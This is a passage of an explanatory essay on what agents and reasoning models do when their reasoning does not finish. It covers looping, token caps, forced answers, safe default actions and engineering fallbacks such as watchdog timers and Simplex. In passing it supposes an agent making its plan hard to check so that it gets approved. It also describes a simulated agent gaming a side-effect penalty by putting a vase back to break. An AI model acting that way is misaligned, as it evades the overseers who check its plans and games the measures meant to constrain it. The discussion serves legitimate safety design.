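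More generally, suppose that changing the probability at one level changes the probability at the next by at most *r* times as much. If *r* is below 1, the rule is called a contraction, and the default can affect the probability at depth *n* by at most *r*ⁿ. In the example, *r* is 0.8. Always copying and always doing the opposite both have an *r* of 1, so under those rules the default never loses its influence.

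With a contraction, the performance profile is useful again, because the agent knows in advance how much accuracy each level will add. It can stop when the next level would add too little to justify the extra computation. The navigation program needs 18 levels to get within one percentage point of 50%, and would need 77 if it tossed a coin only 5% of the time. If the agent knows the rule, it can skip the simulations and solve *p* = 0.9 − 0.8*p*, which gives 50% immediately.

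## What happens when a language model's reasoning does not end?

Language models also fail to finish reasoning, usually because they repeat themselves or reach a length limit while working on ordinary questions, such as school mathematics problems, rather than because they are simulating themselves. These failures are common enough for researchers to measure what different fallbacks do in working systems.

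A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A reasoning model first writes its reasoning, then a special marker that ends the reasoning, then its answer. The model may never write the marker, so the software that runs it usually caps the number of tokens. If the model reaches the cap while it is still reasoning, it gives no answer unless the software intervenes to get one.

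In *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026) repeatedly asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, for the smallest odd prime that divides 2019⁸ + 1. One response gave the right answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens. Another made an arithmetic mistake, rejected 97 and answered 353 after 3,032 tokens. A third tested small primes one by one and was still working on 43 when it reached the cap of 4,096 tokens. The third response was slow but not circular, and it would eventually have reached 97 if it made no mistakes.

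### Why models loop

Other responses repeat themselves. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open models on problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At temperature 0, it always picks the token it rates most likely. They collected 20 responses to each problem at each temperature, and counted a response as looping if the same 30-gram (30 consecutive units of text) appeared at least 20 times.

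All the reasoning models looped at low temperatures, and smaller models looped more. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its responses, compared with 37% for one with 32 billion. Most models also looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 13% of its attempts at the easiest problems and 51% of its attempts at the hardest.

OpenThinker3-1.5B is a distilled model, meaning its developers trained it on text written by a larger "teacher" model, QwQ-32B. It looped in 30% of its responses overall, while QwQ-32B looped in only 4%. A model that had learned perfectly from its teacher would loop just as rarely, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of looping.

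They show how this can happen with an artificial task. A model has to find its way from the centre of a star with five arms to the tip of one particular arm. The training examples take the correct arm 70% of the time and go back to the start 30% of the time. Going back is easy to learn, but recognising the correct arm is hard. A model that cannot tell the arms apart divides the 70% equally between them, which gives each arm 14%. Going back still has 30%, so it is the most likely action, and at temperature 0 the model goes back every time.

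In mathematics, the easy action might be to restate a known fact. On a problem about sorting letters into two-letter words, OpenThinker3-1.5B counted the possible pairings correctly, then got stuck repeating how to form a word. Pipis and colleagues gave the teacher model the text from just before the loop, and it continued without getting stuck.

A model can also loop by repeating a mistake. On a problem about numbers divisible by 22, OpenThinker3-1.5B misapplied the test for divisibility by 11, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake. Each time a model repeats a passage, it also assigns a higher probability to continuing it, which makes further repetition more likely.

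A higher temperature breaks most loops because the model sometimes picks a different action. But it does not teach the student to recognise the right step, and at high temperatures the OpenThinker students still wrote much longer responses than their teacher. Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature a "stopgap".

Software can also block a model from repeating itself. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) tested this on pruned models, which have had some parameters removed so that they take less compute to run. Blocking repeated 8-grams made more responses end, but in the most heavily pruned small models nearly all the extra answers were wrong. For one 14-billion-parameter model, blocking only repeated 32-grams raised the share of responses that ended from 39.2% to 70.0%, with little gain in accuracy. Short repeats are often legitimate, especially in code, so a strict ban can damage good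 reasoning.

### Slow or endless?

JetBrains, which makes software for programmers, ran into this problem when comparing its own model with others. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) says that the 4-billion-parameter reasoning versions of Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 reasoned indefinitely on some prompts. Without a cap, they filled all the available space and scored close to zero. Kojic and colleagues gave every reasoning model a budget of 32,000 tokens, which they call "generous but arbitrary".

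They suspect that the smallest Qwen models had too little reinforcement learning on their own responses, because larger models in the same families stop much more reliably. Temperature may also have contributed, since Kojic and colleagues ran nearly all their tests at temperature 0, where Pipis and colleagues found the most looping.

Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026), in *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection*, measured how unfinished reasoning affects accuracy. They gave 200 AIME problems to a distilled 7-billion-parameter model at temperature 0, with a cap of 10,000 tokens. The model finished 113, after about 4,100 tokens on average, and got 96.5% of those right. It reached the cap on the other 87, and when the researchers searched the unfinished text for an answer, the result was right in 11.5% of cases.

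AIME problems get harder from number 1 to number 15, but difficulty explains only part of the gap:

| Problem numbers | Right when finished | Right when unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 95.5% | 18.2% |
| 6–10 | 95.1% | 11.1% |
| 11–15 | 100% (18 of 18) | 0% (0 of 41) |

The experiment shows only that the 87 responses needed more than 10,000 tokens, although Oladri and colleagues say that the responses never ended. Some might have finished within JetBrains's budget of 32,000 tokens.

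In another system, most of the unfinished responses just needed more tokens. O'Hare (2026), in *The Copy Ceiling*, tested a question-answering system built on Qwen3.8-27B, with and without extra reference material. With a cap of 1,536 tokens, 42 of 234 responses used every token on reasoning and returned nothing. When O'Hare reran the 28 affected questions with a cap of 4,096, only three still had an empty response.

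Knowing early which responses will not finish would save a lot of computation. Based on Oladri and colleagues' averages, the 87 unfinished responses used about 65% of all tokens. The researchers recorded the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it writes) during the first 300 tokens of each response. They then trained a simple classifier to predict from these activations whether the response would finish.

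Such a classifier is usually scored by how often it correctly ranks a random pair of responses, one that finishes and one that doesn't. Guessing would score 0.5, and the model's best layer scored 0.608. Classifiers that used activations did slightly better than ones that used only visible signs such as repetition, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.063). The researchers also replaced any score below 0.5 with 1 minus that score, which makes a useless classifier look better than chance. Oladri and colleagues conclude that the activations contain information about whether a response will end. Even if they are right, the signal is too weak to justify stopping responses on its own.

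### Right, wrong or unfinished

An unfinished response is neither right nor wrong, so it is easy to misreport. If Oladri and colleagues had left out the unfinished responses, their model would have appeared 96.5% accurate, but its accuracy on all 200 problems was 59.5%.

Jiang and colleagues deal with this by estimating three probabilities for every token budget: that the response has finished with a right answer (R), finished with a wrong one (W), or not finished (U). Accuracy among finished responses is R/(R + W), which can fall even as the model becomes more useful. Suppose that R is 40%, W is 5% and U is 55% after 2,000 tokens, and that they are 70%, 20% and 10% after 8,000. Accuracy among finished responses drops from 89% to 78%, but the chance of a right answer rises from 40% to 70%.

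The method comes from a branch of statistics that studies the time until one of several events happens, such as death from different diseases. At each step, an unfinished response has some probability of finishing right and some probability of finishing wrong. Those probabilities determine R, W and U at every budget. A response that reaches the cap counts as evidence that it needs more tokens than the cap allows, not as a wrong answer.

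The estimates depend only on the question and the model, so software can use them before the model writes anything. Jiang and colleagues used them to choose a model and a budget for each question in a set of competition mathematics problems. Their method cost 53.39% less on average than a strong reference policy and answered 96.42% of the questions correctly, compared with 97.30% for the reference policy. The size of the saving depends on the token prices, which were hypothetical. The estimates also stop at the cap used to collect the data, so they cannot show whether an unfinished response would ever have ended.

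### Returning nothing, retrying or abstaining

The simplest fallback is to return nothing. In O'Hare's first set of control experiments, which had a cap of 1,536 tokens and no retries, between 35.7% and 50.0% of the responses in each group were empty. Only 20 questions had answers in every group, which was too few to show a significant difference between the groups.

O'Hare then repeated the experiments with a cap of 4,096 tokens and one retry at 8,192 for any empty response. This reduced the share of empty responses to between 1.8% and 5.4%. Two failed attempts could still use 12,288 tokens and produce nothing. Letting the first attempt continue to 8,192 would have used fewer tokens, because the model would not have had to start over. Starting over makes more sense if the first attempt is stuck in a loop and random sampling could lead the second down a different path.

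A system can also abstain by telling the user that it has no answer. In Oladri and colleagues' results, 87 answers were taken from unfinished text, of which about 10 were right and 77 were wrong. Abstaining on all of them would lose the right answers and avoid the wrong ones, so answering would be better only if the benefit of a right answer were more than 7.7 times the harm of a wrong one.

### Forcing an answer

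Software can instead make the model answer from the reasoning it has done so far. In *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026), when the budget runs out, the software adds a line in the model's own voice saying that it has run out of thinking budget and will now give its final answer. The model then has up to 1,024 tokens to answer.

The researchers also forced an answer every 8,192 tokens, using a copy of the unfinished response so that the original could continue. They could therefore measure accuracy at budgets from about 8,000 to 128,000 tokens in one run. In effect, forcing answers turns the model into an anytime algorithm.

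The quality of those answers depends partly on which responses the researchers cut short. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) took complete responses, kept only the first part of the reasoning and made the models answer. Accuracy hardly changed when the models had the first three quarters of the reasoning, and nearly half of the originally right answers were still right when they had only the first quarter. Some wrong answers became right, because later reasoning had led the model to a wrong answer. But these responses had all ended on their own, so we can learn little from the results about responses that loop.

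*Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) compared the answers a reasoning model was forced to give when its budget ran out with answers from a separate model, Jev, that read the unfinished reasoning. The forced answers were right 56.41% of the time when the reasoning model could use everything it had written, and 57.01% when it could use only about the last 1,000 tokens. Jev was right 64.97% of the time with the same last 1,000 tokens. It was significantly better in 21 of 35 comparisons and significantly worse in none. So a separate model can sometimes answer better from unfinished reasoning than the model that wrote it, though Jev may have known some answers without the reasoning.

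Choosing when to force an answer is difficult. *To Reason but Not to Stop* found that forcing an answer at 16,384 tokens was generally safe for pruned models but improved accuracy only a little. No single token budget worked for all the models, because the right budget depends on how hard each problem is.

### Reasoning after the end marker

Forcing the model to write the end marker doesn't always stop it from reasoning. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, inserted the marker early in responses from four models on five sets of questions. They inserted it either when the model was confident in a trial answer (the DEER method) or when successive trial answers agreed (the DynaSoR method).

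Some models kept reasoning in the space meant for the answer, then wrote a second end marker. QwQ-32B did this in 33.9% of responses on average with DEER, and a distilled 14-billion-parameter model did it in 28.4% with DynaSoR. The other two models did it in less than 3%. When the model had written the first marker itself, this never happened in the responses that Koh and colleagues checked. It was most common when the inserted marker had cut off most of the reasoning.

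The text before the second marker looked like ordinary reasoning. It often contained the word "Wait", which these models tend to write when they reconsider, while the text after it rarely did. Answers with a second marker were typically more than twice as long as those without one, which offset much of the saving from stopping early.

Koh and colleagues suspected that the models' attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token influences the next one, were too low for the inserted marker. When they increased the marker's weight, far fewer responses resumed reasoning. On one set of 500 problems, the distilled 14-billion-parameter model resumed reasoning in 99 responses before the change and in only about 19 of those 99 after it. Accuracy on the 99 fell from 91.9% to 79.8%, so the extra reasoning had probably been helping. Accuracy on the other 401 rose by about 3 percentage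 points, which left the total number of right answers almost unchanged.

This behaviour can make a small budget seem more effective than it is. Oladri and colleagues found that limiting reasoning to 256 tokens preserved at least 95% of their model's accuracy on two easier sets of problems. But their limit applied only to the text before the end marker. *OS-Pruner* (2026) found that several models, when stopped very early, continued to reason in the answer. One of its examples comes from the 7-billion-parameter model that Oladri and colleagues used. Some of the reasoning in Oladri and colleagues' test may therefore have moved to the answer, where the limit did not apply.

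When told to give a final answer, another model, GPT-OSS-20B, gave only that, even if its reasoning had stopped early. For models that write more than the final answer, the software needs a second cap, on the length of the answer.

### When language models write programs that read each other

Theorists of the program game can rule out endless mutual simulation by assumption. Duclaux and colleagues, for example, consider only programs that all halt against each other. But experimenters have to handle whatever programs the players submit.

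In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write the programs. In their main experiment, two copies of the model Kimi-K2 played either a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma or the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid collecting coins. Each copy wrote a Python program, saw the results and its opponent's program, and then wrote a new one, for ten rounds in all. While running, each program received its own source code and its opponent's current code as text.

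The instructions allowed programs to search and analyse their opponents' code as text but not to import other software. They set no time limit and did not mention programs that call each other forever. The experiment seems to have avoided endless calls mainly because the programs read their opponents' code instead of running it. The programs used that code most in the first round. After that, Kimi-K2 mostly studied the opponent's previous program before writing its own, so less of the analysis happened while the programs were running.

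One program in the Coin Game did simulate its opponent. It tried each possible move, predicted the opponent's reply and chose the move with the best result. It predicted the reply with a rule that Kimi-K2 had copied from the opponent's program in the previous round. The rule was to move toward a nearby coin, which required no prediction of anyone else's moves, so the simulation ended after one level. The prediction could be wrong if the opponent had since changed its program.

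In a separate experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked another model, DeepSeek-V3, for programs that cooperate with similar programs. The prompt required a default in case the analysis of the opponent's code was inconclusive. Its suggestions included playing tit for tat and defecting if unsure. Ten pairs of programs, written without coordination, each played 20 rounds. They cooperated in 85.5% of their moves, and in 305 of the 306 cases where both had cooperated in the round before. Unlike CliqueBot, they could cooperate without having identical code.

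A language model can also predict a program's behaviour by reading its code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested this by having models predict whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds against a player who always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time when the researchers had removed comments and disguised the strategies' names, and 84.2% when they had scrambled nearly all the names in the code. Models did worse on strategies that used randomness.

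*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as "approximate interpreters" of each other's programs. A model reads the other player's program without running it, so two such players do not start an endless chain of calls. But the model may predict the program's behavior wrongly, and it can still loop or reach its token cap while reading.

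## Which default action is safe?

A language model that reaches its token cap can return nothing, abstain, or answer from unfinished reasoning. All of these are default actions, as are cooperating and defecting in the program game. A designer can judge any of them by five tests:

1. It does well in the situations where reasoning actually runs out.
2. Nobody gains by making the reasoning run out.
3. The agent can carry it out in the time left.
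4. It remains a good choice when the agent, its copies and other people know about it.
5. Somebody can undo its effects.

The first test estimates what a default costs, and the other four check assumptions behind that estimate.

### The cost in cases where reasoning runs out

Suppose an agent can either stop or hand over to a person. With invented numbers, stopping does 100 units of harm in urgent cases and none otherwise, while handing over always does 10. If 5% of all cases are urgent, stopping has an expected harm of 5, half that of handing over. But the agent uses its default only when its reasoning does not terminate. If 40% of those cases are urgent, stopping has an expected harm of 40, four times that of handing over.

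Urgent cases can be rare overall but common among the cases where reasoning does not finish. Suppose 50 of 1,000 cases are urgent, and reasoning does not finish in 20 of these and 30 of the other 950. Then 5% of all cases are urgent, but 40% of the unfinished ones are. Stopping in all 50 unfinished cases would lead to losses of 2,000 in total, compared with 500 for handing them over. Stopping is the better default only if fewer than 10% of unfinished cases are urgent.

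Such gaps are likely in practice, because urgent cases leave less time for reasoning and hard cases need more. The model that Oladri and colleagues tested, for example, reached its token cap far more often on the hardest problems. A designer who estimates the harm from a default using ordinary cases may therefore be badly wrong. The estimate has to come from cases in which reasoning ran out, and there may be few of those.

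### Safe for whom?

The estimate also depends on whose losses the designer counts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, cooperating by default is safe for the counterpart, which gets at least $3, but the agent may get nothing. Defecting by default is safe for the agent, which gets at least $1, but the counterpart then gets at most $1.

The two players' payoffs don't include effects on anyone else. If the players are shops that "cooperate" by keeping their prices high, a default that is safe for both shops is bad for their customers.

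Stopping a car can protect its passengers but make things worse for everyone else on the road. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis stopped and blocked traffic. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that hundreds of frozen taxis could get in the way during an earthquake, flood or fire.

*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades the harm that AI agents do partly by whether an effect stays within the user's own files and accounts or reaches somebody else. A designer could likewise estimate a default action's effects on the agent, its counterpart and bystanders separately before adding them up, so that a small benefit to the agent does not hide a large loss to a stranger.

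### Who gains if the reasoning runs out?

An opponent can affect how often an agent's reasoning times out. If the agent cooperates on a timeout, as the second version of BudgetBot does, the opponent can cause a timeout and defect, and will do so unless the delay costs more than the extra $1 it earns by defecting. If the agent defects on a timeout, the opponent has no such reason to delay, although in the 2013 tournament a program could still delay to lower a rival's score.

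Sometimes every default gives somebody a reason to cause delay. Suppose a company runs a fraud check on each payment, and the check sometimes times out. A thief gains from slowing the check if the default is to approve the payment, and a competitor who wants to disrupt the company's business gains if the default is to reject it. The designer has to consider who can cause a delay and how much damage they could do. One of these people may be using the agent, or the agent itself may gain from a delay. For example, if unchecked plans go ahead, an agent that wants its plan approved has a reason to make that plan hard to check.

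Deception, like delay, can lead an agent to take its default action. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, warns in its guidance for them that someone may deceive Claude to trigger a harmful intervention. The company prefers cautious responses, such as raising concerns or declining to continue, to drastic independent action. An agent tricked into taking its default action does less harm if that default is cautious.

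### Is there time to carry it out?

A default action also takes time to carry out. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres a second detects an obstacle 150 metres ahead, and its brakes can slow it by 6 metres a second every second. Without braking, it would reach the obstacle in 5 seconds, but it needs 75 metres to stop, so it must start braking within 2.5 seconds. If it reasons for 4 seconds and then brakes, it hits the obstacle at about 23 metres a second.

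The reasoning budget therefore has to end early enough to leave time for the default. If some defaults take longer than others, the agent loses some of its options as it thinks. In this example, the agent might still be able to steer around the obstacle after 3 seconds, when it can no longer stop in time.

The default also must not depend on reasoning that could itself run out of time. If an agent waits until a timeout to compare the worst outcomes of all its options, it may not have time to finish. It can avoid this by making the comparison and storing the result before it starts the reasoning that might not end.

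### What if every copy does the same?

The cost of 10 for handing over is based on a person being free to take over. That is reasonable if cases arise separately, but copies of an agent tend to run into difficulty at the same time.

Waymo's cars treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), this had worked in smaller power cuts. In December 2025 the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights in one day, and so many requested confirmation at once that the requests backed up. Some cars waited for replies and added to the congestion.

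This can happen quickly. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once every 10 hours, and each request takes a person one minute. That makes 100 minutes of work an hour, so five people can usually answer immediately. If a power cut makes 200 cars ask at the same moment, the last reply comes after 40 minutes.

Copies of an agent can also obstruct each other. A car that gives way whenever it is unsure may be safe among human drivers, but two such cars could wait for each other forever at a narrow bridge. After the San Francisco power cut, some of the stopped taxis were blocking other taxis, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Clearing them might require moving particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats every car as independent.

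A designer should therefore choose the default as a policy for all copies of the agent. Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and look for the best response to all of them. A designer can similarly imagine 1,000 copies running out of time at the same time.

A default can also change the outcome just because others know about it, as with DUPOC and CUPOD. A default that works only while it is secret will fail once somebody reads the code.

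### Can somebody undo it?

When an agent has to act before its reasoning reaches a conclusion, its default action is more likely than usual to be a mistake. A default that somebody can reverse limits the harm. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to clean up generated files. Moving a file to the Trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, is a reasonable response, but deleting it permanently may not be.

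Whether an action counts as reversible depends on who has to reverse it, and how quickly. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses a strict standard. An action has a side effect if it changes something important outside the agent, such as a bank account or a database, and the agent cannot freely reverse the change by itself within agreed limits on time and cost. By this standard, sending an email has a side effect even if the sender can apologise later.

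Some irreversible effects are much worse than others. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) proposes measuring the difference by comparing how many states of the world the agent can still reach after an action with how many it could have reached otherwise. In the simplest version, the penalty is the fraction of all states that the action puts out of reach. Suppose a world has 20 states, all reachable if the agent does nothing. An action that leaves 18 reachable gets a penalty of 0.1, and one that leaves 5 gets 0.75. A cruder measure, which checks only whether the agent can return to the state it would have been in, gives both actions the maximum penalty and penalizes breaking one vase as much as breaking a hundred.

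Krakovna and colleagues tested both measures in a simulation where an agent had to push a box out of its way. With the cruder measure, the agent took the shortest route and pushed the box into a corner, where it got stuck. With the finer one, the agent took a longer route that left the box movable.

Lost time is also irreversible. If a car stops and blocks an ambulance, restarting the car does not undo the delay.

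### Why doing nothing is not neutral

Doing nothing looks like the obvious default because it takes no time and seems to leave nothing to undo. Researchers have studied this assumption because they need a baseline for measuring how much an agent changes the world.

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) consider an AI that maximises *u* − μ*R*, where *u* measures success at the AI's task, *R* is a penalty for changing the world, and μ is the weight of that penalty. To measure change, they compare the world with one in which nobody turned the AI on. They suggest making that possibility concrete by starting the AI with a signal that has a tiny chance of getting lost.

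Even this comparison is difficult, because "any action (or inaction) has repercussions" that spread into the future. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore look for changes that matter. One method takes many broad facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange, and compares their probabilities with and without the AI.

An agent that is already running cannot choose never to have started. Krakovna and colleagues show what can go wrong if it tries to restore the world in which it never acted. In their example, a vase is on a conveyor belt and will break when it falls off the end. The agent earns a reward for taking the vase off the belt. If it is also penalised for every difference from the world in which it never acted, it can collect the reward and then avoid the penalty by putting the vase back, because the vase breaks in that world. Several versions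 of the penalty led to this behaviour in their simulations.

The agent stopped doing this when Krakovna and colleagues compared each action with doing nothing for that one step. Whether doing nothing is safe, however, depends on what the agent has already done. If the agent has taken the vase off the belt, doing nothing leaves the vase safe, but if the agent put it on the belt, doing nothing lets it break.

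If an agent driving on a winding road stops acting at any moment, the car will crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent penalized only for side effects that doing nothing would avoid would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the coffee would spill in the crash anyway. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans add in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) that inaction can be dangerous from the start if the agent takes over from a human driver in a moving car. An expert can sometimes design a safe policy to use instead, but this takes time and is not always possible.

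Sometimes the best default is to clean up before stopping. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door on its way to the shops. If it leaves the door open, the wind may knock over a vase inside. An agent that has to cut its reasoning short while the door is open should close it, even though that means taking another action.

To account for delayed effects, Krakovna and colleagues predict what would happen if the agent did nothing from that point on. An agent whose default is to do nothing could make the same prediction before each step, to check that the default would still be safe afterwards. It would then avoid leaving a vase on the belt while it considered what to do next. The check uses some of the budget, and it cannot help a car on a motorway, which needs a different default because no single step makes inaction safe.

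These examples also affect how designers judge whether a default does harm. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calls an agent's performance detrimental if people would have been better off with no agent deployed. This is a sensible standard for deciding whether to deploy an agent. A default that ends the agent's involvement can fail it, because a user may be worse off with a task abandoned halfway than if the agent had never started.

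### Doing nothing, stopping or continuing

In a moving car, doing nothing means sending no new commands, stopping means braking, and continuing means following the last planned route. These three defaults are easy to confuse because they have the same result when a machine is standing still.

Doing nothing works best when an agent has prepared an action but not yet taken it. Leaving an email unsent or an invoice unpaid for an hour usually does little harm, and the agent can still send or pay it later. But if the email contains an urgent warning, not sending it could be the worst choice. Anthropic similarly tells Claude never to regard an unhelpful response as automatically safe, even though Claude can always avoid its absolutely prohibited actions by refusing.

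Stopping makes sense when the danger comes from the agent's own activity, as with a saw or a moving robot arm. It also gives the agent more time to think, but it can leave a task half done. Anthropic compares the agent to a surgeon, who should decline to operate if they have doubts rather than stop partway through. An agent that can foresee that its reasoning might not finish should therefore do as much of it as possible before starting the task.

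The best argument for continuing is that the last plan came from reasoning that did finish. Engineers face this choice when a computer that controls a machine misses a deadline. *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (2021) explains that the designer must decide whether to end the late calculation or let it run, and what signal to send in the meantime. Two common choices are to repeat the last signal and to send zero. Giving every calculation more time would prevent some missed deadlines, but it can make the machine perform worse the rest of the time.

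Schenato (2009), in *To zero or to hold control inputs with lossy links?*, compared these two choices for signals that get lost on the way to the machine. Neither was better in general, even in very simple systems. For example, suppose a machine is 4 metres from its target, and each signal moves it half of the remaining distance. The first signal moves it 2 metres, which leaves 2 metres to go. If the next signals get lost, its distance from the target is:

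| Signals lost in a row | If it repeats "move 2 metres" | If it stays still |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 metres | 2 metres |
| 2 | 2 metres past the target | 2 metres |
| 3 | 4 metres past the target | 2 metres |

Continuing with the last plan is better if one signal gets lost and worse if three do. It is also a poor choice when something unexpected keeps the reasoning from finishing, since the plan did not allow for that event.

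### Asking a human

The agent can ask a person, who may know what the user wants, have the authority to decide, or notice something the agent has missed. Asking also leaves most options open while the agent waits. But Pochampally points out that an agent that asks about everything defeats the purpose of having an agent.

Pochampally tested ten language models on 156 short scenarios in which an agent could act, ask for permission, ask for missing information, or refuse. Each model chose to act less often when the action could not be undone, with drops ranging from 17 to 63 percentage points. Some of the scenarios differed in other ways, so reversibility may not explain the whole effect.

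Every model asked less often when it carried out the task itself than when it only judged a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. So a model that recognises when it should ask may still fail to do so. Explicit rules seem to help, since three of the models followed written rules almost perfectly in separate tests. A designer who wants an agent to ask when its reasoning does not terminate should therefore give it a written rule to do so instead of relying on its judgement.

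Asking for help fails if nobody can answer in time. The San Francisco power cut also knocked out mobile networks, and Axios noted the danger of driverless taxis losing contact with the people who assist them remotely. An agent therefore needs another default for when no reply comes. It could, for example, continue its last plan while that remains safe, then stop.

### The best worst case, a random choice or the best guess

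An agent that doesn't know how likely each outcome is can choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means defecting, which guarantees the agent at least $1 even if others know its default. But two agents that both do this miss the gains from cooperating.

The rule also ignores how unlikely the worst outcome is. In the example with invented costs, the agent always hands over at a cost of 10, because stopping could cost 100. If only 2% of the cases that run out were urgent, stopping would cost 2 on average. Marklund and colleagues object similarly to measuring AI performance against the worst possible result, because that result is what a capable and malicious agent would achieve, whereas most worries about AI concern agents that do harm as a side effect of pursuing something else.

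If an agent chooses at random, an opponent cannot predict its choice, and copies of the agent can end up doing different things, like the drivers who split between two roads. Cars can also spread out their requests for help by each waiting a random length of time before asking. But a random choice is a bad default if any of the options is disastrous. A car that tosses a coin between braking and accelerating towards a pedestrian will accelerate half the time. The designer has to be able to recognise the dangerous options and remove them first.

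Acting on the best guess uses whatever the agent has worked out so far, and an anytime algorithm can provide such a guess at any point. But the most likely explanation may be wrong, and the action that suits it may then be terrible.

An accident in October 2023 shows how this can happen, although the system reached the wrong conclusion instead of running out of time. A hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, who was then hit by a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi dragged the pedestrian 20 feet while pulling over (Autoblog, 2023). According to Cruise's recall notice to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, its cars would either pull over or stay still after a collision, depending on the type. The system mistook this one for a collision from the side, so it tried to move out of traffic (Fortune, 2023).

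Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a car is 95% sure it has had a side collision, and that there is a 5% chance that a person is lying in front of it instead. Pulling over does 1 unit of harm after a side collision and 1,000 if a person is there. Staying still does 10 either way, because the car blocks traffic. A car that acts only on its best guess would pull over, since 1 is less than 10. But the expected harm of pulling over is about 51, so the car should stay still. Pulling over is better only if the chance that a person is there is below about 0.9%.

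## How do builders of real systems choose and test defaults?

Builders of cars, aircraft and spacecraft face the same choice as the designer of a FairBot. They must decide what the machine should do when a computation has not returned an answer in time. The computers that control these machines can miss deadlines because of a bug, a crash, a lost signal or an unusually hard problem. The cause is seldom an endless regress like that of two naive FairBots, because the machines rarely simulate themselves.

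### Watchdog timers

A watchdog timer is a countdown that a program has to keep restarting. *The Linux Watchdog driver API*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes a basic version:

1. A program opens the watchdog, which starts a countdown of, say, 60 seconds.
2. While the program is working normally, it "pings" the watchdog every few seconds by writing some data to it. Each ping restarts the countdown.
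3. If the program crashes or gets stuck, the pings stop.
4. The countdown reaches zero, and the watchdog restarts the computer.

The watchdog doesn't have to determine whether the program would ever finish, so the halting problem does not affect it. But it detects only missing pings, so a program that sends pings from inside an endless loop will never trigger it, and neither will one that sends them from a separate task while the main calculation is stuck. The programmer should therefore place the ping after a piece of work that has to finish within a known time.

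Restarting works well after a random memory error, which probably won't happen again. It doesn't help a program that gets stuck whenever it receives a certain input. For example, two naive FairBots would start calling each other again.

The watchdog on Ingenuity, NASA's small Mars helicopter, triggered a different default, which was to keep the helicopter on the ground. During a rotor test in April 2021, the timer expired while the flight computer was switching from "Pre-Flight" to "Flight" mode, and the test ended early, according to NASA's *Mars Helicopter Flight Delayed to No Earlier than April 14* (2021). The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (2021), which ran the mission, said that the timer had worked as planned.

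NASA tested two solutions before the first flight but did not eliminate the problem. The helicopter failed to take off for its fourth flight on 29 April. NASA (2021) explained that each attempt had a 15% chance of failing this way, and scheduled another for the next day. If attempts are independent, the chance of two failures in a row is about 2%, and a flight takes 1.18 attempts on average. A day's delay did little harm because the helicopter was safe on the ground. In the air, it would have needed a different default because it could no longer avoid flying.

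### The Simplex architecture

A restart or a cancelled flight interrupts the task. The Simplex architecture continues it with a simpler program. The computer scientist Lui Sha explains the idea with an example about sorting a list. BubbleSort is a slow program that is simple enough for engineers to prove correct. ComplexFastSort is usually much faster, but nobody has proved that it always gives the right result or even that it always halts. Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, combines them as follows:

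1. The system gives the list to ComplexFastSort and starts a timer based on that program's promised speed.
2. ComplexFastSort can change the list only through a verified component, which lets it rearrange items but not add, alter or delete them.
3. If ComplexFastSort finishes in time, the component goes through the list once to check that it is in order.
4. If the list is in order, the system uses it. If the result is wrong or late, BubbleSort sorts the list instead.

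The final list is always correct, whatever takes the place of ComplexFastSort. Sha points out that it could even be a person.

The timer has to leave enough time for BubbleSort. Sorting 10,000 items can take BubbleSort about 50 million comparisons, or half a second on a computer that makes 100 million a second. If the user needs the list within one second, the system has to stop ComplexFastSort slightly before half a second has passed. Replacing BubbleSort with a faster verified program would leave more time for the unverified ComplexFastSort.

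It is easy to check whether a list is in order, but often impossible to check whether a steering command is the best one. Simplex therefore checks only whether the simple controller could still keep the machine safe after the command, which is easier to determine. If it could not, the system rejects the command and the simple controller takes over. Otherwise the system accepts the command, which may still be a poor one.

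The Boeing 777 similarly has two flight controllers. The normal controller is complex, and the secondary controller uses rules that Boeing developed for the 747 and that had been in use for more than 25 years. Sha says the normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

### When should the simple controller take over?

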